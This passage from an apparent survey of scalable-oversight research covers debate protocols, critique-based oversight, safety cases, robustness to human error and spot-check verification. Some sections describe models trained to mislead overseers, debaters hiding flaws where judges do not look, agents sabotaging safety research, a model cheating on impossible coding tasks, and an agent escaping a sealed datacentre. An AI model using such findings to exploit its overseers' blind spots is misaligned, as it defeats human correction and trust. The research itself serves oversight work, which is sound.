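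The researchers compared three protocols. In the basic one, the overseer estimated the score directly. In the second, the model listed the words it was aiming for, and the overseer only had to decide whether the program would guess them all. In the third, a second model criticised the list by naming bad words that the program would supposedly guess too early, and the overseer judged these critiques. The table gives the true score per clue after training. The numbers in brackets come from runs in which the model also earned a reward for misleading the overseer.

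| Overseer | Estimates the score directly | Checks a list of target words | Judges critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 3.29 (3.29) | 3.11 (3.11) | 2.95 (2.87) |
| Lazy | 3.06 (2.71) | 3.11 (3.11) | 2.95 (2.87) |
| Negligent | 2.78 (1.73) | 2.70 (2.35) | 2.95 (2.87) |
| Biased | 2.69 (1.46) | 2.76 (2.38) | 2.60 (2.40) |

In the basic protocol, the negligent overseer estimated an average of 4.22 words per clue, but the true score was 2.78. Even without a reward for deception, the true score tended to level off during training while the overseer's estimate kept rising, as expected from Irving's argument. With that reward, the true score fell to 1.73, but the overseer still estimated 4.00.

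Critiques compensated completely for laziness and negligence. This follows from the design, since an overseer that no longer goes through the word lists can't skip part of them. The overseer also made only about two comparisons per clue instead of nine. But critiques didn't correct the bias, because the biased overseer misjudged the critiques too. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences in the table may be due to chance.

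The developer with the delete command might read in a critique that the branches are on the shared server. This would help if she had overlooked that fact, but not if she wrongly believed that nobody used those branches. A real person can also skip the critique, whereas the simulated overseers always read it.

### Letting the critic overrule people

Irving's protocol is a debate in which Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may overrule some of the human answers. It chooses a classifier R, a rule that marks each question as rejected (1) or not (0). If the debate puts a rejected question to people, Bob can replace their answer with any other. In return, Bob must keep its rejections rare:

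Pr[R(x) = 1] ≤ ε for x drawn from μ.

To see why this helps, suppose that Alice's claim is false and that her argument works only because people get certain questions wrong. By Claim G, these questions make up at most a fraction ε of μ, so Bob may reject exactly those and supply the right answers. Alice then has to argue as if people made no mistakes. People needn't know where they go wrong, as long as Bob does. Irving concludes that if both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

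The protocol also gives Alice a reason to avoid strange questions. Questions that never come up naturally don't count towards Bob's limit, so Bob can reject any number of them.

However, Bob can overwrite correct answers too. Suppose only 1,000 of the million natural questions bear on whether caffeine improves learning. Bob is allowed to reject 10,000 questions, so it can reject all 1,000 and win even if caffeine works. Alice would need evidence from a much wider range of questions, or steps that a computer can check without asking anyone.

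The designer could instead choose a narrower distribution. If μ covers only 20,000 questions about education research, Bob can reject at most 200, so Alice can build her case on the remaining 800 about caffeine. But Claim G then requires people to be right on 99% of questions about education research, which may be harder than the average question. Theorists have since tried other ways of limiting errors. Chen and colleagues count errors as a share of the questions asked during the computation, which avoids having to choose μ. Li and colleagues use arguments that don't depend much on any small number of steps.

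### A frozen copy of the critic

Bob can't write down the classifier, because it needs a verdict on every possible question. Irving therefore uses a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, in its place:

1. The debate starts with a question.
2. The organiser saves a copy of Bob in its current state. This copy is Cliff.
3. The organiser draws questions from μ and asks Cliff about each, to check that it doesn't reject too many.
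4. Alice and Bob debate. If they reach a question that Cliff rejects, Bob decides the answer.

The organiser resets Cliff to its saved state after every question, so Cliff can't become stricter during the debate. The check in step 3 needs no human answers and can be thorough. In a sample of 10,000 questions, a Cliff that rejects 2% instead of the permitted 1% would reject about 200 instead of 100. Alice and Bob both know what Cliff will do, so Alice can plan her argument around the rejections.

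The main unsolved problem is that Cliff has to work out which questions to reject before the debate shows which ones matter. Irving suggests building Cliff up gradually as the debate narrows, but doesn't know how. Different branches of an argument can lead to the same question, so the designer can't simply give each branch its own share of the permitted rejections. The effect of limiting the debaters' computing power is also unclear, since Bob can then reject only sets of questions it can describe efficiently. Irving expects some useful guarantee to remain, but isn't confident.

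The organiser also has to know μ. The induced distribution is easy to observe, because the organiser can record which questions trained debaters ask. But if μ is the induced distribution, accepting Claim G means assuming that people are rarely wrong on the questions the debaters choose, which is what was in doubt. Claim G is more plausible if μ is the natural distribution, but it may be that nobody knows exactly what that distribution is.

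### Can anyone measure ε?

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could establish ε when many important questions have no known answers. Irving replied that teams with more time and expertise can sometimes give more accurate answers, and that comparing these with ordinary answers gives some information about ε if μ is known.

This should work fairly well for carelessness. Suppose a team re-examines 2,000 natural questions and finds 20 mistakes. If the team is right each time, the error fraction is probably between 0.6% and 1.5%. But the team can't find mistakes that it shares with everyone else, and those may be the ones a debater can rely on most.

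Irving's other suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on a task such as AI safety research, and then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this "isn't amazing". It shows how much protection is possible without stopping progress, but not how much is necessary. If progress stops at an ε of 2% and people are wrong on 3% of questions, the protocol is unsafe, and this procedure would not reveal it.

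Dai also offered an analogy in which a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop, replaces the people. Alice and Bob debate whether one program stops. Only a tiny fraction of all programs are relevant to the answer, so Bob can reject all the relevant ones, and Alice will struggle unless she can prove her claim without the oracle. Dai asked whether Bob gets to choose the classifier after seeing the question. Bob does in the version with Cliff, where the question comes first.

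Irving's reply covered only how to set ε and did not address the analogy. The caffeine example suggests that Dai's worry extends to ordinary topics, at least when μ is broad and Alice needs human answers about one narrow subject. The protocol would then be safe mainly because it rarely lets anyone establish anything. Human questions overlap more than questions about arbitrary programs, so Alice may sometimes find another way to establish her point, but nobody has shown how often.

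Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, called for a more complex theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and manipulation can produce errors in a predictable direction. Claim G could accommodate some of this if x included the circumstances as well as the question. The same delete command would then count as a different question after 50 prompts than as the third prompt of the day, so an agent that chooses when to ask would also be choosing what to ask.

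### The debate safety case

In a safety case, a developer gives reasons and evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Developers send a question to a sealed datacentre, let the agent work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper and reset the datacentre. The main danger Buhl and colleagues consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by producing false results.

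The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game close to optimally.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

The claim that good play leads to correct answers depends on human judgement. A model that imitates human judges decides the debates, and its verdicts must be reliable on the questions that come up in them, so accuracy on natural questions isn't enough. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to "wash out" during training and worry only about systematic ones.

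This is only partly reassuring if raters are careless. A simulated judge doesn't get tired, and independent mistakes in the human answers it learns from may largely cancel out. But if most raters overlook footnotes, the simulated judge will learn to overlook them too, and debaters can learn to put flaws in the footnotes.

Buhl and colleagues suggest testing human judges in trial debates and comparing their verdicts with known answers in fields such as mathematics. They caution that accuracy in mathematics may not carry over to other fields, that people may have biases nobody has thought of, and that it is unclear how low the systematic error has to be. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. Among other improvements, they propose letting debaters block types of claims that people are likely to get wrong.

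People who judge each part of an argument separately may be right about every part and still accept a false conclusion, because a debater could use the same word in different senses in different parts. Cross-examination can expose this trick, but it isn't part of the newer protocol that Buhl and colleagues had in mind.

In the fourth claim, they assume that every remaining error has the worst possible result, because they can't tell where human judgement fails. They then argue that sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent can get away with. Suppose sabotage takes ten bad actions, and the agent performs 200 actions per run with an error rate of 1%, or two bad actions per run on average. If errors are independent, only about one run in 25,000 contains ten or more. But the average is also two if one run in five contains ten bad actions and the others contain none. The developer therefore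 has to know how errors cluster as well as how common they are.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes safety cases for AI alignment more broadly. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas much of the AI work justifies a system after it is built. By the industries' standard, a company would have to consider how raters might fail before designing the debate, and keep looking for new failures afterwards.

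### Correlated errors in AI research

A year later, three of the four people behind that safety case co-wrote a more pessimistic paper, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). It considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe, and argues that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

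Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the others. Suppose an agent makes two kinds of error equally often, and reviewers catch 90% of one kind but only 10% of the other. At first, they catch half of all errors. If training eliminates the errors they catch, nine out of ten remaining errors are the kind they usually miss, and their catch rate falls to 18%. The reviewers are as careful as before, but a test on the original mix of errors would still put their catch rate at 50%.

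Errors may also be more correlated than in human research, because the agents share weights, training data and training methods. Suppose ten studies find a new model safe, and each would miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If they all rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all miss the danger when the assumption is false, the chance is at least 5%. A reviewer who checks each study separately may find nothing wrong with any of them.

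Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing debate protocols can handle this, because these protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence. Their argument is mostly theoretical. They cite serious errors by AI systems, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, but these are errors that somebody caught. Establishing how many errors reviewers miss is much harder. In most sciences, later research would eventually expose the missed errors, but they fear that a company might release a dangerous system first.

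### When the location of the errors is known

If designers know what an overseer overlooks, they can try to correct for it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting a person's feedback as a judgement of what she believes the AI did, which may differ from what it did.

They describe each piece of AI behaviour x by a list of features. Let aᵢ(x) be the degree to which feature i is actually present, bᵢ(x) the degree to which the overseer believes it is present, and rᵢ how much she likes or dislikes it. The true value of the behaviour and her rating are then

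value(x) = Σ aᵢ(x) rᵢ and rating(x) = Σ bᵢ(x) rᵢ.

The designer knows the ratings and wants to learn the values behind them. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a reviewer overlooks a security vulnerability in a piece of code. Suppose she gives valid code 10 points and would subtract 50 for a vulnerability. She rates this program 10, although its true value to her is −40. If she overlooks every vulnerability in the code she reviews, her ratings contain no information about how much she dislikes them. An AI that learns from these ratings could even conclude that she likes vulnerabilities.

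Suppose she also rates a second valid program with a vulnerability, but notices the vulnerability this time and gives the program −40. A designer who knows what she noticed in each program can work out that noticing the vulnerability lowers her rating by 50 points, and can correct the first rating to −40. In general, the designer can recover the true values if the actual features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the features she believed she saw in the examples. This can work even if she makes many mistakes, provided that the designer knows what she believed each time.

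Designers rarely know this, so Lang and Forré suggest estimating it with an AI model. Designers could prompt a capable model to consider the code as a typical human evaluator would, or use an earlier version of the model, which might have blind spots similar to a person's. Lang and Forré call these ideas preliminary. A model that can imitate what people say may not internally represent what they believe, and an earlier version may overlook different things than a person would.

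With approval prompts, the designer could start with something simpler, such as how long each command was on screen. If the developer approved a long command within half a second, she can't have read it, so her approval isn't evidence that she wanted it. But the method also requires that people notice every kind of problem at least occasionally. If she never refuses a command that deletes shared branches, the designer can't infer from her clicks how much she would mind losing them, under any model of her beliefs.

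## Arguments that still hold when some human answers are wrong

A designer who doesn't know which questions people get wrong can accept only arguments whose conclusions would hold despite some wrong answers. The claim that most studies of caffeine found an improvement in learning can still hold if people misread many of the studies, but a single error can overturn the claim that every clause of a contract is right. In 2025 and 2026, theorists designed several protocols with this requirement. They were mainly responding to a weakness in debate that arises even when people judge perfectly.

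### Flaws that nobody can find

Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. She divides the candidates for the smaller factor into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows the number isn't prime, because the Miller–Rabin test can show that quickly without finding the factors. But to win, Bob has to name the range that contains the smaller factor, and nobody knows a fast enough way to find it. If he guesses wrong, Alice's claim about that range is true, and she wins.

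In an obfuscated argument, both debaters can know there is a mistake without either being able to find it. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments with human debaters.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument, so that Bob can check every step. For a large piece of software, Alice would have to document how and why each part works in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. This loses the main advantage of the original proposal, in which the debaters develop only the part they disagree about.

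### Catching a lie without knowing where it is

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob can catch a mistake without knowing where it is. Suppose Alice says that caffeine improves learning because 66 of 99 published studies are sound and support this. If a majority doesn't support it, at most 49 studies do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least about a 26% chance of picking one that Alice is wrong about. If Alice claims only 50 supporting studies, one mistake is enough to overturn the majority. Bob's chance can then fall to 1 in 50, and he can be sure of finding the mistake only by checking all 50.

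Li and colleagues measure this with a number from complexity theory called fractional block sensitivity, ρ. To calculate it, Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more. Every set B of subclaims whose reversal would overturn Alice's conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that satisfies this:

ρ = min Σᵢ tᵢ, subject to Σ_{i∈B} tᵢ ≥ 1 for every such set B.

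Bob then picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she is wrong about form one of these sets, because correcting them all would give the true conclusion. The weights in that set add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of her wrong subclaims with probability at least 1/ρ.

In the example with 66 studies, each of them gets a weight of 1/17 and the others get zero, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues describe the case of two thirds without fixing the number of studies, and round ρ to 4. In a contract where all 1,001 clauses must be right, an error in any one can overturn the conclusion, so each clause has a weight of 1 and ρ is 1,001.

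Whether a study is sound may also be too hard for one person to judge, so the protocol repeats the procedure on smaller and smaller claims:

1. Alice states her answer to the original question.
2. She breaks the current claim into q subclaims and states whether each is true. If her answers don't add up to the claim, she loses.
3. Bob calculates ρ. If it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using the weights, and they return to step 2 with that subclaim.
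5. After d levels, a person answers the remaining question. Alice wins if her answer is the same, and loses if it isn't.

If the original answer is false, the debate stays on a false claim at each level with probability at least 1/ρ, so over d levels Alice loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With a limit of ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64. Checking everything would mean answering 99³ = 970,299 questions. Running the debate 200 times catches the lie with a probability of about 96%, and a person answers only 200 questions, one per run.

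The saving depends on how clear the majority is:

| Studies that Alice says support the claim, out of 99 | Mistakes that would overturn the majority | ρ | ρ³, for three levels like this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 162 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 8 |

Li and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the other does. An honest Alice always wins with a true claim if she can find an argument within the limit. If her claim is false, Bob can follow the same simple recipe whatever strategy she uses. These guarantees hold for every individual question.

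The protocol depends on Alice being able to find an argument within the limit. Otherwise, it can reward her for exaggerating even when her main claim is true. Suppose caffeine does improve learning, but only 60 of the 99 studies support this. With a limit of 4, Alice loses at once if she is honest, because ρ is 5.5. If she claims that 66 studies support it, she is wrong about only six of them, and Bob has a 91% chance of missing these. A higher limit would solve this problem but require more runs.

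Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better as long as it treats human judgement as a black box. If ρ is at least 4 at each of three levels, a checker that is right 95% of the time must ask at least 0.9 × 64, or about 58, questions. If it asks fewer, there is always a set of final questions that it is unlikely to ask and whose answers could reverse the conclusion. The count includes questions that Bob has to settle while looking for the flaw. In doubly-efficient debate, for example, a person answers only one question, but Bob may first have to work through all 970,299.

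A protocol could get around this limit only by using some knowledge of how human judgement works, much as some classical interactive proofs use the internal structure of the computation. Li and colleagues think doing this with people is implausible, since it would require something like reading the code of human judgement.

### The estimator that admits uncertainty

This protocol builds on prover-estimator debate, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed as an answer to obfuscated arguments. Alice again breaks a claim into subclaims, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose estimate she considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. At the next level, Bob estimates probabilities for the parts of that subclaim, and Alice is rewarded if they conflict with his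 earlier estimate in the direction she named. At the last level, a person's judgement replaces Bob's estimate.

In the example with the 600-digit number, Bob can say that each of the 100 ranges has about a 1% chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where it is either, so whichever range she picks, Bob's estimate is probably off by only one percentage point. She earns almost nothing, and Bob wins with an honest estimate.

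The same strategy could let Bob defeat true arguments by casting a little doubt on every subclaim. To prevent this, the theorem requires Alice's argument to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, however the errors are related. The claim that no range contains a factor is not stable for small ρ, because with 100 ranges, a 1% chance of error on each can make the claim certain to be false.

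An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the ones before it. Chen, Li and Xun found the mistake and corrected it in a July 2026 revision. The ρ in the corrected definition is the fractional block sensitivity.

An honest Alice with a stable argument earns an expected reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any Bob. If her claims are false, a suitable Bob can keep her expected reward close to zero, whether or not her argument is stable. Stability therefore affects only how many true claims can win. But the guarantee against false claims holds on average over many questions, and Bob's strategy may have to be tailored to Alice's. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable with dominant strategies.

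Another practical problem is that the bound on Bob's work grows with 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims. For 99 subclaims this factor has 90 digits, so Alice would have to break a claim into only a few parts at a time.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small Llama models, with one, three and eight billion parameters, using prover-estimator debate. The debates were over questions about long texts, with larger AI models in place of the human judge. Bob's estimates didn't improve reliably, and Alice's average reward stayed near or below zero. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and Bob's estimates were all close to 50%.

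Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, and not merely to scale. Their evidence for this is weak. Alice barely changed during training, so the experiment shows little about what she would learn if training worked. Their debates were also shallow and contained no deliberately hidden flaws. They write that the results don't refute the theory, and suggest making the judge's verdicts less noisy before trying again.

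### Spot checks without an opponent

If a conclusion still holds when enough of the answers are wrong, the verifier may not need Bob. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if changing any share of the human answers up to ε leaves its result the same. If a changed answer leads to different later questions, the computation continues with those questions.

This ε differs from Irving's, which is the share of natural questions that people get wrong. Here ε is a property of the task and measures how many wrong answers one computation can tolerate. Even if people are wrong on only 1% of natural questions, an AI could build a computation in which they are wrong on 20%.

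One version of the protocol works as follows:

1. The AI carries out the computation and records every question and its answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short digital fingerprint of the record, which prevents it from changing any answers later.
3. It proves, by a standard cryptographic method, that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result. No person is involved in this step.
4. The verifier picks some entries at random, and the AI reveals them.
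5. People answer the same questions. The verifier rejects the claim if any answer differs from the record.

The computation still gives the correct result if no more than a share ε of the recorded answers is wrong, so a false result means that more than ε of them are wrong. Each random check then has a probability below 1 − ε of finding no error, and the probability that q checks all find none is below (1 − ε)^q. For ε = 5% and 90 checks, this bound is 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%. The same number of checks is enough whether the record contains a thousand answers or a million.

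This version is secure only against an AI that can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure against an AI with unlimited computing power, but it needs more checks when later questions depend on earlier answers. In both versions, the verifier must have a description of the procedure the AI is supposed to follow. How to check a task that nobody knows how to do remains an open question.

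The restriction to robust computations is hard to avoid. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that efficient proofs of this kind cannot exist for every computation that consults an oracle. If the result depends on every answer, a single wrong answer could be anywhere, so the verifier has to check them all. In a contract with 1,001 clauses, one of them bad, 90 random checks find the bad clause only 9% of the time.

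Bob's weighted choice can do better than uniform sampling when some answers matter more than others. Suppose the conclusion about caffeine requires that a majority of the 99 studies support it and that one particular measure of learning is valid. Alice again claims that 66 studies support it. A wrong answer about the measure, just one of the 100 answers, would overturn the conclusion. Even so, ρ rises only from 3.9 to 4.9. Bob checks the measure about a fifth of the time and a study the rest of the time.

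### When the person at the end slips

Buhl and colleagues list good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements for debate to work. The proofs by Li and Chen and their colleagues support this separation. The proofs hold even when some answers in an argument are wrong, but they assume that the person who checks an answer judges it correctly.

Neither paper considers a careless checker, but the effect is easy to calculate. Chen and colleagues state that the verifier rejects if any check fails. Li and colleagues don't say how to combine repeated runs, but they count a lie as caught once Alice loses, which implies that she must win every run.

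If the person who answers the last question makes a random error 2% of the time, an honest Alice wins all 200 runs with probability 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. The protocol that catches 96% of lies therefore also rejects 98% of true claims. Chen and colleagues' protocol, with 90 checks, accepts about 16% of true claims.

If five people vote on each question and their slips are independent, the vote is wrong less than once in 10,000 questions. This makes a large difference over 200 runs:

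| Who answers the last question | Chance that an honest Alice wins all 200 runs |
|---|---|
| One person who slips 2% of the time | 2% |
| Five such people, independent slips | 98% |
| Five such people, one question in 1,000 misleads them all, other slips independent | 81% |
| Five such people who always make the same mistakes | 2% |

Voting requires 1,000 answers instead of 200, which is still far fewer than 970,299. But if people share the same mistake on just one question in 1,000, almost a fifth of true claims will fail, and most tests of human accuracy would be too small to detect the mistake.

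The designer could also accept a claim despite a few failed checks. If Chen and colleagues' protocol runs 200 checks and allows up to seven mismatches, a true claim passes about 95% of the time and a false one at most about 3.5% of the time. Allowing for failures is harder in Li and colleagues' protocol because a single run reveals so little. An honest Alice would lose 2% of the runs and a lying one might lose only 3.5%, so telling them apart with 95% confidence would take about 1,300 runs.

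The designer has to know the slip rate to set such a limit. If judges slip 3.5% of the time, an honest Alice loses as often as a lying Alice does when judges slip 2% of the time. Fatigue alone could raise the slip rate from 2% to 3.5% over a long day.

Alice can allow for mistakes she can predict. If she knows that nearly everyone will reject a study because they overlook one of its strengths, she can leave that study out of her count. For a conclusion with 70 supporting studies, she can do this four times before ρ exceeds 4. Here the robustness of the argument protects against human error, because the conclusion still holds when people misjudge some of the steps. Alice can't do this with random slips, since she doesn't know when they will happen.

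Shared mistakes can also keep a lie from being caught. With one level, people would have to misjudge 17 of the 66 studies before a false claim about the majority was safe from detection. With three such levels, Alice's argument rests on 66³ = 287,496 final answers, and 17³ = 4,913 mistakes in the right places, or 1.7% of the answers, are enough. Mistakes scattered at random would almost never line up this way, but Alice chooses how to break up the claims and can look for places where they do. Each extra level means less work to check the argument relative to its size, but also lowers the share of answers that must be wrong to defeat the check.

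In a comment on the announcement of prover-estimator debate, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people always found cheerful claims more probable than gloomy ones. Irving replied that a systematic bias like this can make the result wrong even if people answer every question in the full argument, so the problem would exist even without debate. He was particularly worried about AI safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety method will work.

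In the example with the studies, Bob picks only from the studies that Alice says support her claim, so whenever she is honest, the right answer to every question that reaches a person is yes. A lazy person who notices this may stop reading and always answer yes. Alice then wins every time, even when she lies. If the person reads only 13.6% of the questions, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused the planted commands, the probability of catching a lie in 200 runs falls from 96% to 35%.

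The designer could word half the questions the other way round, for example by asking whether a study has a serious flaw. A person who always says yes would then make honest debaters lose about half their runs, and somebody would notice.

Wrong verdicts can do even more damage in training. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters who have to learn from the verdicts how the judge decides. For every constant d above 1, they construct a problem in which the best deterministic learner makes d mistakes if every verdict is correct. If k verdicts are wrong, every learner makes on the order of d × k mistakes.

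In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the supposedly correct answer after each guess, and if k of those answers are wrong, the learner makes roughly k more mistakes, plus some smaller terms. A debater gets less information, because the verdict shows only whether the argument succeeded. Lechner and colleagues chose their problems to make learning hard, so wrong verdicts may do much less harm in real training. But a low rate of wrong verdicts doesn't guarantee a similarly low rate of mistakes in the trained model.

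### Arguments that need every step

In comments on the announcement *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes, who first described obfuscated arguments, objected that the stability condition excludes too much, since every step has to be right in a mathematical proof or a chain of reasoning. She pointed out that anyone can block obfuscated arguments by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is recognising the honest ones among them, and in her view the new protocol doesn't do this for the examples that started the discussion. She was commenting on the earlier definition of stability, but the corrected one also excludes long chains, since ρ equals the number of steps.

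Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural when the steps rest on human judgement. If each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right only 37% of the time, and a careful reader should doubt it with or without a protocol. Such arguments are still needed, however. A company that wants to know whether an AI agent can escape from a sealed datacentre needs to know that every exit is closed, and learning that most of them are helps little.

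Asking several people each question, as Chen and colleagues suggest, reduces slips but doesn't change the structure of the argument. Suppose five people judge each of the 1,001 clauses in a contract, and the majority decides. That gives 5,005 answers, and three wrong ones about a bad clause are still enough to hide it. To find at least one of the three with 99% probability, the verifier would have to check about 3,900 answers. Asking more people about each clause wouldn't help, because the share of answers that must be wrong to hide a bad clause would stay at about one in 2,000.

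The designer could settle for a weaker conclusion, for example that at least 95% of the clauses are right. A few hundred spot checks can support that conclusion, but the client may still lose millions over a single wrong clause.

In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, so that no human has to judge them. Debate would then only have to handle claims that rest on evidence. They hope that every relevant claim is one of these two kinds, but they call this optimistic. A legal contract doesn't obviously fit either kind, since every clause matters and only people can judge whether a clause is fair.

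Brown-Cohen and Irving show that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports each basic claim. The construction goes back to John von Neumann, who used majority votes to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. Barnes thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better if they had looked for independent evidence. She also mentioned cases where there may be no independent evidence that people can follow, such as an AI that has learned to translate a language without seeing any translations. It might correctly judge that a sentence is right without having an argument that a person could check.

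Someone also has to judge whether the pieces of evidence are independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether people can do this even for three pieces. If all 66 studies of caffeine use the same faulty exam, and nobody can see the fault by reading one study at a time, every study will pass when checked individually.

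## When the human carries out the checks and may slip

Unlike Li and Chen and their colleagues, Zhang and colleagues allow for mistakes by the person who checks an answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol* (Zhang and Sedoc, 2025), a forerunner of the theory, assumed that the reviewer could confirm every valid answer and find every error before getting tired.

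### How the evidence adds up

In the example of the conference schedule, the AI claims that there are no conflicts. Before the review, the organiser writes a complete list of requirements, such as that the two sessions with a speaker called Lee don't overlap. Neither the schedule nor the list may change after that. The review then works as follows:

1. The organiser draws a requirement at random and asks the AI for the relevant entries.
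2. She compares these with the original records and checks whether the requirement holds.
3. If the check fails, she rejects the schedule.
4. If it passes, her evidence score rises. She accepts the schedule once the score reaches a threshold that she set in advance.
5. Otherwise she draws again. If she runs out of rounds, she rejects the schedule.

She may also ask the AI to explain something, but this uses up a round without adding evidence.

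The score depends on two numbers. The first, q, is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a check that she carries out correctly. The second, c, is a lower limit on the chance that she does carry it out correctly. Even if every botched check passes, a false claim passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The score starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. The threshold is 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable probability of accepting a false claim. For δ = 5%, the threshold is 20.

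By Theorem 1, she accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the AI does. The proof resembles an argument about a gambler who starts with £1 and stakes everything on each check. A win multiplies the money by 1/q̄, and a loss takes all of it. When the claim is false, each bet wins with probability at most q̄, so the gambler's average wealth never rises above £1, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in twenty.

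Theorem 2 covers true claims. Let a be a lower limit on the chance that an honest AI gives an adequate answer. If K passed checks are enough to reach the threshold within the budget, she accepts a true claim with probability at least

a₁c₁ · a₂c₂ · … · a_K c_K.

A review is (δ, γ)-certified if these limits guarantee that she accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and rejects a true claim from an honest AI with probability at most γ. Each extra check makes the first guarantee stronger and the second weaker.

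### Ten requirements and one conflict

Suppose the schedule violates one of the ten requirements on the list. A random check has a one in ten chance of picking the violated requirement, so q is 0.9. If the organiser never slips, her score is 19.1 after 28 passed checks and 21.2 after 29, so she needs 29. If she overlooks half of the conflicts she examines, q̄ rises to 0.95 and she needs 59.

She can also see a conflict where there is none. The table assumes that the AI always answers adequately and that her slips are independent:

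| Organiser | Checks needed for δ = 5% | Chance that a true claim survives them |
|---|---|---|
| Never slips | 29 | 100% |
| Overlooks half of the conflicts she examines | 59 | 100% |
| Wrongly fails 2% of sound items | 29 | 56% |
| Does both | 59 | 30% |

Zhang and colleagues use the same c for both kinds of slip, which makes their guarantees weaker than necessary. For c = 98%, the rule requires 30 checks and guarantees that a true claim is accepted about 55% of the time. For c = 50%, it requires 59 checks and guarantees practically nothing for true claims, although an organiser who only overlooks conflicts would accept every sound schedule. A designer could avoid this by estimating the two error rates separately.

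The organiser could guard against false alarms by rejecting the schedule only if she finds the same conflict on a second look. If her false alarms are independent, a true claim then passes 29 checks about 99% of the time. But if she overlooks half of the conflicts on each look, she would confirm only a quarter of those she examines and would need 119 checks.

She could also tolerate a few failures, as in acceptance sampling. The US military used this method to judge equipment on delivery, and *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) applies it to labelled data. If she makes 64 checks and allows up to three failures, a true claim passes 96% of the time and the schedule with one conflict passes less than 5% of the time, provided she overlooks no conflicts. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) uses a far more lenient verifier, who rejects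 only if more than half of the repetitions fail. That works because each repetition is very likely to expose a false proof. In the schedule, a check exposes the conflict only a tenth of the time, so this rule would let almost everything through.

Random checks are a poor method for a list this short, because an organiser who never slips could check each of the ten requirements once. Random checks save work on long lists, but only if a false claim violates a fair share of the requirements. Chen and colleagues require something similar.

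A schedule may contain just one conflict, and even a small conference has many requirements to check. Ten sessions produce 100, because each session needs one check that its speakers and room are available, and each of the 45 pairs of sessions needs one check for rooms and one for speakers. If the organiser carries out 90% of her checks correctly, she needs 332 passed checks to accept a schedule. In the version that Zhang and colleagues work out, she has time for only 20. She therefore rejects every schedule, even those without conflicts, which satisfies Theorem 1 but makes the procedure useless.

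Theorem 1 also covers only one review of one fixed claim. If the organiser sends a rejected schedule back, the AI can revise it and try again. If 20 false schedules each have an independent 5% chance of acceptance, the chance that she accepts at least one is about 64%.

### Effort, load and fatigue

To describe what c depends on, Zhang and colleagues propose the formula

c = f(e, ξ) · exp(−ℓ / r(ξ)).

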